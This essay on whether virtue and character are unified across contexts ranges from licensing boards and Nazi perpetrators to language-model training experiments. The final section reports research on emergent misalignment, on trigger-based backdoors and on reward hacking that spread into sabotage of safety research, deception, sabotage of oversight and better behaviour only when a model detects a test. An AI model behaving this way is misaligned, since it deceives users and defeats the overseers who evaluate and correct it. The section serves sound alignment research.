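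The findings also bear on a dispute about moral expertise. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus held that moral experts normally act without reasoning, just as an expert driver eases off the accelerator without thinking when she leaves the motorway. Dare objects that a driver can succeed without being able to explain what she does, whereas ethics requires people to give reasons that others can discuss. He may be right that a moral expert needs this ability, but ethics professors have plenty of it, and it evidently isn't enough to make them moral experts.

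### Tests of good character

Licensing bodies have often required good character as well as competence. In Britain, the General Medical Council could remove doctors from its register for "infamous conduct". The article *Some Penal Cases* (1917) calls registration "an announcement of character as well as of professional qualification". It concedes that the standard was meant to catch notorious offenders and could not guarantee personal excellence.

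When such a body considers what someone has done in private, it is usually assuming that character is general. The police figures give some idea of how reliable that assumption is. Suppose that 5 in every 100 applicants to a police force would go on to commit serious misconduct. Griffin and his colleagues found that the odds of misconduct were about 2.4 times as high for people with a paid account, which would mean about 11 in 100 among users of the site. If the force rejected every applicant with an account, it would turn away eight harmless applicants for every one who would have committed serious misconduct. It would also admit nearly all the future offenders, because few of them have accounts. Private conduct of this kind predicts misconduct better than chance, but it is a poor reason to end someone's career.

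Another justification in the 1917 article is that patients must be able to trust doctors. This justification does not require character to be general. If everyone in a town knows that a doctor swindled his brother, some people may avoid him even when they are ill, though he has never cheated a patient. But the public can also lose trust in people for bad reasons. In 1917 a doctor's neighbours might have stopped trusting him because of a divorce.

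A licensing body could better predict how an applicant will behave at work by asking whether the private wrong involved the same reasons and temptations as the job. A man who stole from an aunt who had trusted him with her savings should probably not become a financial adviser. A single fight outside a pub matters much less for that job.

The nurse's tax returns fall between these cases. They are dishonest, but they involve money and an anonymous office, and her work involves neither. If she has reported her errors for twenty years, the body has much better evidence of how she treats patients and should give it far more weight. If she has only just qualified, her tax returns may be almost the only evidence it has.

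## Divided lives and ordinary perpetrators

Among the Chicago police officers and the financial advisers, misconduct at work was weakly correlated with infidelity at home. Perpetrators of the Holocaust are a harder test for the unity of a life, because some of the men who murdered Jews were affectionate husbands and fathers. Some writers think that these men divided themselves in two, or did not apply the standards of home to their work. Others think that they had one set of standards for both, by which they judged the killing to be right.

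### Lifton's idea of doubling

The best-known account of a divided perpetrator is *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. Lifton interviewed 28 doctors who had been important in Nazi medicine, but only five had worked in concentration camps, three of them at Auschwitz. He also interviewed 80 former prisoners who had worked on the medical blocks at Auschwitz. A German professor wrote to the former Nazis to introduce Lifton, and about 70 per cent of those approached agreed to talk. Lifton spent at least four hours with most of the doctors and 20 to 30 hours with several. He checked what they told him against trial records, diaries and other people's accounts. Most of the doctors wanted him to see them as decent people who had made the best of a bad situation, and none reached a clear moral judgement of his own actions.

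Lifton defines doubling as a division of the self into two parts, each of which works as a whole self. Doctors at Auschwitz selected which prisoners would work and which would go to the gas chambers. Lifton thinks that to do this, a doctor formed an "Auschwitz self" that could cope with everything in the camp, and kept his earlier self so that he could still see himself as a humane doctor, husband and father. In his account, the doctor avoided guilt because the Auschwitz self carried out this work, and the process was mostly unconscious.

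Doubling differs from dissociation, in which part of the mind splits off and often stops responding to its surroundings, and from multiple personality, in which the selves may not know about each other. According to Lifton, the doctor knew that he was selecting people but did not regard it as murder. He was not a hypocrite in the usual sense, because he sincerely thought that he was decent, while hypocrites know they are breaking the standard they claim to live by. Lifton calls doubling a choice for which the doctor is responsible, even if much of it was unconscious.

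### Eduard Wirths

Eduard Wirths became chief doctor at Auschwitz in September 1942. Before that he had been a conscientious country doctor. Lifton reports that he went on treating Jewish patients after the law forbade it, seeing them secretly at night in his consulting room. But he also came to believe that Jews were a danger to Germany. In the camp he opposed random brutality, and Lifton notes that he was the only doctor there who kept to wartime rations.

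At first Wirths objected to selections because he thought doctors should treat patients. But according to Lifton, Wirths was soon fighting to put doctors in charge of selections, partly because he believed the commandant's men were gassing people who were fit to work. That control also brought power. Wirths performed selections himself and, Lifton records, pressured reluctant colleagues to do the same.

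Wirths's wife and children lived with him at Auschwitz for some months. His daughter, whose earliest memories were of the place, told Lifton that he had played warmly with them and was always kind. As an adult, she spoke of his family and his job as "two worlds". When Wirths went into hiding after Germany's surrender, he wrote to his wife that his greatest guilt was towards her and the children. He later killed himself. Hermann Langbein, a political prisoner who had been his secretary, told Lifton he believed Wirths killed himself because he had a conscience.

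Much of this fits the idea of doubling, but the two worlds were not really separate. In his first letter from Auschwitz, which Lifton quotes, Wirths told his wife that the work there had to be done "for our children". He was using his love for his family to justify his work. Lifton allows for such connections and says Nazi beliefs and the regime's authority linked the two selves in every doctor. But the more they have in common, the less it explains to call them two selves.

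Lifton also says that every Nazi doctor at Auschwitz doubled. He includes one who avoided selections, and Josef Mengele, who adapted so readily that Lifton wonders whether he needed to double. Lifton decides that Mengele did, because he befriended children and then drove some of them to the gas chamber himself. But if kindness and murder in the same person are enough to establish doubling, the idea only redescribes the contrast it was meant to explain.

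### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) studied a battalion of about 500 men, most of them too old for the front. Their average age was 39, and many were dock workers, lorry drivers or salesmen from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. Browning used the records of two judicial inquiries, in which investigators questioned 210 former members.

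On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them that they had to round up the village's 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp, and shoot the women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward.

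More men got out of the shooting during the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, and others hung around the trucks looking busy. One policeman asked to stop when he found that he was about to shoot a mother and daughter from Kassel, in Germany. Most carried on until dusk, by which time the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

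Trapp's offer rules out the excuse that the men had no choice. Those who refused suffered little for it. A lieutenant who had asked for other duties the day before later returned home to Hamburg and was promoted. Browning also doubts that the Nazis had selected or indoctrinated these men for killing, since the men were mostly apolitical and had grown up before Hitler came to power. He puts more weight on conformity and careerism. One man said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Two who refused said a police career did not matter to them because they had businesses to return to. The killing also became easier after Józefów, when the men mostly forced Jews onto trains or hunted those who had escaped. They would say that they had only stood in the cordon during a deportation.

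Daniel Goldhagen, an American political scientist, used the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men killed because they shared a hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany, and thought Jews deserved to die. He discounted the excuses in their testimony unless other evidence supported them, and stressed that the men were often cruel without orders.

Goldhagen had good reason to distrust the testimony. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators* reports that fourteen members of the battalion went on trial in 1967. Under German law, racial hatred could make a killing murder, so a man who admitted to it might have helped convict himself. Browning acknowledges that the men said almost nothing about antisemitism, which could mean either that it didn't matter or that it mattered too much. But Goldhagen's rule also excludes much of the evidence that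 could have counted against him. In a 1998 afterword, Browning added that the battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who seem to have behaved much like the Germans although they had grown up in a different political culture.

People can be sickened by a task they believe is right, so the men's distress does not settle the dispute. A German army psychiatrist who had treated men from other shooting units told Lifton that about 20 per cent of those who did the killing had broken down in some way. About half of those who broke down were troubled mainly by how unpleasant the killing was, and only the other half seemed to have moral doubts. These figures are one doctor's estimate, given decades later, but they are a reason not to take vomiting or heavy drinking as evidence of a conscience.

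### The railway official who never asked

The policemen at Józefów saw their victims, but many people who made the Holocaust possible did not. MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a railway official, J, who schedules trains. Early in his career J was curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him to attend to his own job, and he stopped asking. During the war his trains carried munitions, and also Jews to extermination camps. J later says, sincerely, that he did not know, that it was not his place to know, and that he did his duty.

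MacIntyre believes him and still finds him guilty. A role sometimes excuses us from considering consequences. An examiner should give the prize to the best candidate, even if it will make him more arrogant. But a clerk in a lost property office should not return a gun to a dangerously paranoid owner, although returning things is the clerk's job. To tell such cases apart, people have to think of themselves as more than the roles they occupy. They also need family, friends or colleagues with whom they can question what a role demands.

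Some societies make it difficult for virtues to govern a whole life. In the 1970s MacIntyre took part in a study of American power companies. Their executives tended to answer much the same question differently depending on whether they were thinking as executives, parents or citizens. As executives, they could not seriously consider reducing how much electricity people used. They seemed unaware that their answers changed.

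MacIntyre argues that such people help to keep themselves divided. They need self-discipline to stop thinking whenever a question leads beyond their role, and practice to switch standards without noticing that the standards conflict. They therefore share responsibility for what they fail to see. This argument is convincing about J, who had been curious and trained himself not to be, but less convincing about someone who grew up with the habit and never had an occasion to question it.

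J is also less divided than the executives. MacIntyre notes that J could proudly defend his way of life, in which a good person does the duties of each role and does not meddle in anything else. He applied this principle as a father, as treasurer of his sports club and on the railway, so his life had a kind of unity. But he failed to rank his ends, because he never asked whether anything mattered more than doing his job. The two policemen with businesses at home may have refused more easily because they had a life outside the police from which to judge it.

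### How people set their standards aside

Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, explains how people can do terrible things without giving up their moral standards. Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, thinks that people normally avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. This self-condemnation has to be activated, and people can prevent that at four points:

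- They can see the act differently, by finding a moral justification for it, giving it a harmless name or comparing it with something worse.
- They can play down their own part, by putting the responsibility on a superior or spreading it across a group.
- They can ignore or minimise the harm.
- They can blame the victims or think of them as less than human.

In his speech at Józefów, Trapp offered his men several of these. He said the orders came from above and reminded them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Some witnesses also remembered him saying that the village's Jews had helped the partisans. When the men later said they had only stood in the cordon, they played down their own part in the killing.

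Some experimental evidence supports this account. In a 1975 study by Bandura and two colleagues, participants chose how strong an electric shock to give people who did badly at a task, though nobody received one. They chose stronger shocks when they had heard the people described as animal-like, and when a group shared responsibility for the decision. Bandura also expects people to change gradually. He quotes a prison guard whose job was to strap down the legs of condemned men. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but over 126 executions it became "just another job".

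Bandura assumes that the killer still has the standards he is not applying. This is hard to establish about people who justify what they do. If a man says he is killing to protect his country, he may be silencing a conscience that would otherwise condemn him, or he may simply believe it. Bandura cites Goldhagen's view that many of the killers were more than willing, and thinks that hatred of a group makes it easier to set one's standards aside. But someone who hates a group thoroughly enough may have no standards against killing its members.

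### Convinced rather than divided

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the camps, is the most disputed case. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on his trial in Jerusalem, and argued in 1963 that he had no motive beyond his own advancement and could not think from anyone else's point of view. That would make him rather like J. The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth later studied what he wrote and said while hiding in Argentina in the 1950s, including recorded conversations with other former Nazis. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) she describes a committed antisemite who played the dull official in court.

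Haslam and Reicher take the same view in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), and report that Eichmann's one regret before the trial was that he had not killed more Jews. He may have been boasting to an admiring audience, just as he was trying to save his life in Jerusalem. But his conduct during the war supports the boasts. Haslam, Reicher and Birney report in *Questioning authority* (2016) that he challenged his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when Himmler wavered about deporting the Jews of Hungary. A man who only followed orders would have had no reason to do that. Arendt may still have been right that he could not imagine other people's points of view, since fanatics often can't.

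The historian Claudia Koonz argues in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that many Germans came to believe what the Nazis taught them, that they had duties only to their own ethnic group. A conscience includes a view of whom we have duties to as well as what those duties are, and Koonz writes that the sense of righteousness this morality gave killers may have left them with a clear conscience. On this view, a man who was gentle with his own children and helped to murder Jewish children was following the same rule in both cases.

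The psychologists Haslam and Reicher call such people engaged followers. They think people do harm for a leader when they identify with him and believe in his cause. In laboratory studies modelled on Milgram's, participants were least likely to continue when the experimenter told them they had no choice, and most likely to continue when he appealed to the needs of the experiment. Haslam and colleagues also cite research on secret wartime recordings of German prisoners of war, which are better evidence than court testimony because the men did not know anyone was listening.

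Some doctors at Auschwitz also seem to have believed in what they were doing. When a prisoner asked one of them, Fritz Klein, how he reconciled the killing with his medical oath, he answered that a doctor removes a gangrenous appendix, and that the Jews were the gangrenous appendix of mankind. Klein thought of the killing as medicine, so he did not need a second self to reconcile it with his oath.

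Conviction explains Eichmann and Klein better than doubling does. It explains the policemen at Józefów less well, since they showed little pride in what they had done and avoided talking about it. They may have believed in the cause and only hated the work. In October 1943 Himmler praised SS generals for having stood among heaps of corpses and remained decent, so the Nazis expected killing to be hard even for people who thought it was right. But a man who believed in the cause could have given a better reason, at least to himself, than fear of looking like a coward. Most likely, the battalion contained men of both kinds, and some of the reluctant ones came to believe in the killing because they had already done it.

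### No comparison group

To find out whether divided people are more likely to become killers, researchers would have to compare perpetrators with similar people who never killed. Neither Lifton nor Browning could make that comparison. If American power executives keep their roles apart without noticing, plenty of harmless people probably do too, so a divided life cannot be enough to turn someone into a murderer.

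The men who refused at Józefów are the closest we have to a comparison group, since they faced the same choice on the same morning. But the investigators wanted to know who had shot whom, and the surviving explanations for the refusals are about careers, nerves and, in the lieutenant's case, having known many Jews through his business. We can't tell from them whether these men were kinder at home or more honest at work than the others.

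Nobody knows how many perpetrators were kind at home. Wirths became well known partly because the contrast in his life was so striking, and a doctor who was brutal everywhere would have attracted less interest. The evidence about his family life comes largely from his own letters and from a daughter who was very young at the time.

### A killer who is kind at home

Suppose a man plays gently with his daughter in the evening after sending other children to their deaths. A defender of local virtue might say that he has the virtue of kindness at home but not at work. Whether that is right depends on why he is gentle with her.

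If he has doubled, his gentleness may be real, but it also helps him to kill. Wirths wrote to his wife that when she and the children were with him at Auschwitz, one could feel nothing of the war. Kindness usually makes people notice suffering, but his home life helped him not notice it. It would therefore be odd to call his gentleness a virtue that merely failed to extend to the camp.

MacIntyre's lecture is stricter, holding that a person must have the virtues of integrity and constancy to have any others, so a divided man has none. By integrity MacIntyre means being the same kind of person in every setting. The awkward result is that Eichmann, if he was a convinced Nazi wherever he went, comes closer to integrity than Wirths, who was more divided. MacIntyre could reply that moral agents must also expose their standards to criticism, which a fanatic refuses to do. But then unity is worth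 little unless people are willing to question the commitments that unite their lives.

On Bandura's account, the man has a general standard against cruelty but repeatedly suspends it. He would then have part of a broad virtue rather than the whole of a local one. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam, kept applying the standard. In 1968 he came upon American soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai, landed between them and the survivors, and had his gunner cover the soldiers while he got the villagers out. He also helped rescue a small boy who was clinging to his dead mother. Thompson said afterwards that he had a son of about the same age at home, which gave him a reason to save someone else's child.

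If the man is convinced, he believes his kindness should have a boundary. But if he comforts his daughter because she is frightened, he had the same reason to comfort the children he selected, who were frightened too. If he comforts her only because she is his, or because she is German, he is showing love or loyalty, which may be good for her but is not yet kindness. He might answer that Jewish children were a danger to Germany, but Wirths could hardly have said so honestly, because he had once treated Jews simply as patients. Those secret appointments are better evidence of kindness than his games with his own children, since he took a risk for people whose only claim on him was that they were ill. By the time he was selecting prisoners at Auschwitz, he no longer treated illness as a reason to help, and his gentleness at home does not show that he still had the virtue.

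## Whether trained conduct spreads across contexts in language models

Researchers can copy a language model, train each copy on different examples, and put the same questions to all of them. This is close to bringing up the same person twice and comparing the results, which nobody can do. Researchers know what they added in training, so they can change one thing at a time. They can also train good or bad conduct in one area and then measure it in another, which would be very hard with people.

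These experiments use two kinds of training. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model on example responses, which makes it more likely to give similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Experiments on language models can show whether narrow training always has narrow effects, and what makes the effects spread. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and have nothing like a childhood, so these experiments cannot show how people learn. They also examine only what models write and do, not whether a model could have a virtue.

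### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training in bad conduct leads to bad conduct in unrelated areas.

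In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They chose eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and generated 6,000 questions on each. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and gave every copy the same 44 test questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

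Training the model on wrong answers made it misbehave broadly, whichever subject the answers came from. Training it on correct answers did not, so further training alone was not the cause. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misconduct appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With code, it appeared only once three-quarters were wrong.

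In a control described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course. The wider misconduct largely disappeared. Wichers and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that a model instructed to misbehave during training is less likely to misbehave later without those instructions.

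The control suggests that the act alone does not determine what spreads. A programmer who writes flawed code for a class does the same thing as one who secretly gives it to a customer, but we have reason to distrust only the second in other situations. The models' conduct followed the same pattern, although this does not show that they had reasons for what they did, as the programmers do.

### Why bad conduct spreads

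Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to an internal persona. They used a program to break the model's internal activity into about two million recurring patterns, then looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misconduct in the badly trained copies.

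On this explanation, a model learns from its reading to imitate many kinds of character. A villain might give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens the model's imitation of a villain, including the villain's other habits. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that training on examples of a particular type of character spreads misconduct more strongly than training on incorrect advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies persona-related patterns before any harmful training and argues that these patterns are a cause of the misconduct, not just a way to describe it afterward.

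Whether this supports global traits depends on where the personas come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models and searched a million web documents for text related to those patterns. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Villains in stories tend to be bad in everything they do. If models' conduct is consistent across contexts because writers make their characters consistent, the experiments show that people imagine character as unified, which situationists never denied.

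In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The trained models misbehaved more on closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct across 12 combinations of model and training data. They also found no general pattern of misalignment that carried over from one badly trained model to another. Their account resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, except that Li and colleagues can measure similarity before they see the results.

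Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, the model would be getting worse at maintaining any character rather than switching to a bad one.

The experiments that strengthen or weaken a pattern are good evidence that personas play some part, because they change conduct directly. But a single bad persona cannot explain all the results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on flawed code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise describe the misconduct as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Most of these findings would fit a persona that has a stronger effect in situations similar to its training.

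### Conduct that depends on the context

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger. The wider misconduct then appeared only with the trigger. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites related work by Chua and colleagues on models that reason in writing before they answer.

It is hard to say whether a model like this has a local or a global disposition, because its misconduct covers many subjects but depends on a single cue. Someone who tested it on a hundred topics without the cue would conclude that it behaved well everywhere. The bankers' honesty may likewise have depended on whether they were thinking about work.

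A model's behavior also depends on the kind of request. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that badly trained models can still refuse plainly harmful requests while misbehaving in open-ended conversation.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied reward hacking in "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking" (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where the tricks worked. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Safety training on ordinary chats then improved its behaviour more in chat than in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions.

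Claw Times, a news site, reports that with some of Anthropic's earlier Claude models, training that worked for conversation did not fix their conduct when they acted with more autonomy. Their conduct improved mainly in the setting where the training took place, as a defender of local virtue would expect.

Trained conduct can also spread partially. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems. The models showed no misconduct on the researchers' 44 questions, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The effect extended beyond cheating at code but was much narrower than general malice.

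How developers teach a model good conduct seems to affect how widely the model applies it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples of good agentic conduct with training on documents that explain why such conduct is desirable. Adding the explanations led to better conduct in situations outside the training. Similarly, in Judd's experiment, the boys who understood refraction did better when he moved the target.

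### Whether good conduct spreads

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran the largest test of good conduct, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm, and generated conversations that called for them in 12 domains, including medicine, law and business. One copy of a model spent 5 per cent of its reinforcement learning on these conversations, where it was rewarded for good conduct, and another copy had the same amount of ordinary training. The first copy did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and there was a statistically significant decline on three.

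The researchers then trained the model using only conversations about health and tested it on other subjects. It did better on 17 of 19 tests. Four of the results appear below, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score.

| Test outside health | Ordinary training | With good conduct in health |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
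| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, and a score of 0.400 on the programming test is still poor. But health conversations and impossible programming tasks have little in common on the surface, so this is quite far transfer.

The improvement depended on what the training rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement. The model refused more often, in 23.9 per cent of responses on the tests of conduct compared with 13.2 per cent, but this does not fully explain the improvement, because it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither copy refused.

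Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many tests of conduct, and the average correlation between tests was only about 0.11, even lower than among Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty. Yet training a model in one domain improved its conduct in several others, so low correlations between tests are compatible with a good deal of transfer. This does not prove that honesty lessons would have carried over for the children, but Hartshorne and May's low correlations are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

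Good training in one subject can also remove most of a model's general misconduct without fully removing a bad habit in another. Wang and colleagues took a model that misbehaved after training on flawed code and retrained copies of it on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the general misconduct, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5 per cent. But the copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code.

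Jagadeesh and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to give bad medical advice. On one health test, the model trained in good conduct lost 0.31 points, almost as much as the 0.35 lost by a comparison model. On the test of general misalignment, it lost only 0.08, while the comparison model lost 0.36. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might also have protected it. *Context Awareness*, a forum post, also reports that models trained to have a certain character resist the spread of misconduct.

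### A test of ethical theories

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* whether a model can pick up a whole ethical outlook from narrow training. They wrote four sets of principles: a consequentialist set, which judged acts by their results; a deontological set, based on duties and rules; a set that drew on Aristotle's account of virtue; and a set that told the model to serve human beings. They used a separate model to rewrite answers to harmful requests to fit each set, then fine-tuned copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on the rewritten answers.

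Some copies were trained only on requests for help with harassment, and others only on requests for help with illegal acts. The starting model gave unsafe answers more than 90 per cent of the time. On a test covering many kinds of harm, even the worst of these copies gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model.

The copies also differed in the expected directions when asked whether they agreed with statements about ethics. Copies that had learned only to handle one kind of harmful request, on consequentialist grounds, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. Some statements were about whether to follow a moral rule when breaking it would do less harm, and judging them comes closer to ranking ends than anything the other experiments measured. But the surveys of ethics professors showed that people can agree with a statement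 without acting on it. The results were also less clear for the principles about serving people, and the starting model already tended to agree with statements about virtue, so the copies' agreement with those statements is weak evidence.

Del Pinal and colleagues compare this with the way people use social roles to predict what others will do. They argue that if an institution acquires an AI agent advertised as utilitarian, the agent should be reliably utilitarian in many situations. They also found that the principles that worked best after broad training did not always work best after narrow training. They draw conclusions about how to choose principles for training models, but do not apply them to human virtue.

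### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a companion paper, uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly a response shows some trait, and let w be how many times more likely training makes that response. Then:

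change in the average of s = Cov(w, s) + average of (w × Δs)

The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more common. The other term measures how the trait changes within a given response. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. If 60 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones sound confident, then 40 per cent of all answers do. If training makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely, that share rises to 44 per cent, even though the grader scored only correctness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested this with internal patterns in a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. A pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, though the size of the change varied.

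Training in varied environments favors general strategies because each local trick gets less practice. In 1,000 rounds of training in one environment, a trick that works only there could earn a reward every time. If the same 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick has only ten chances to earn a reward, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety allows a general strategy to dominate even if it is rare at the start.

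Training in varied environments can produce a broad disposition, but it does not determine which one, and the result need not be good. A model could learn to tell the truth in every environment, or to work out what the grader likes and provide it. Similarly, a child whose parents and teachers all reward honesty may learn to be honest everywhere or to please whoever is watching, and her behavior would look the same in either case until nobody was watching.

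Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to tell such strategies apart. They used invented documents to teach versions of a model that its grader wanted one thing and others, such as its users, wanted something else. Versions with more reinforcement learning acted more in line with what they had been taught the grader wanted. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect.

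### Other models and hidden tests

Results may also depend on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that they did for emergent misalignment in the Qwen2.5 models. Most of the experiments on bad conduct also used artificial examples, with thousands of wrong answers in a row. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human writing, broad misconduct appeared only if the models had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

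A harder problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a Claude model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. A model that behaves well on 50 different tests may therefore have learned to behave well only in tests, and this local disposition would look like a global one.

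Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. Training in good conduct improved the results on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. The smaller gain might reflect what those tests cover, or some of the improvement might not extend to ordinary use. Hartshorne and May could copy their pupils' answers in secret and be fairly sure that the children suspected nothing, but researchers who test language models often cannot be sure that a model has not detected the test.
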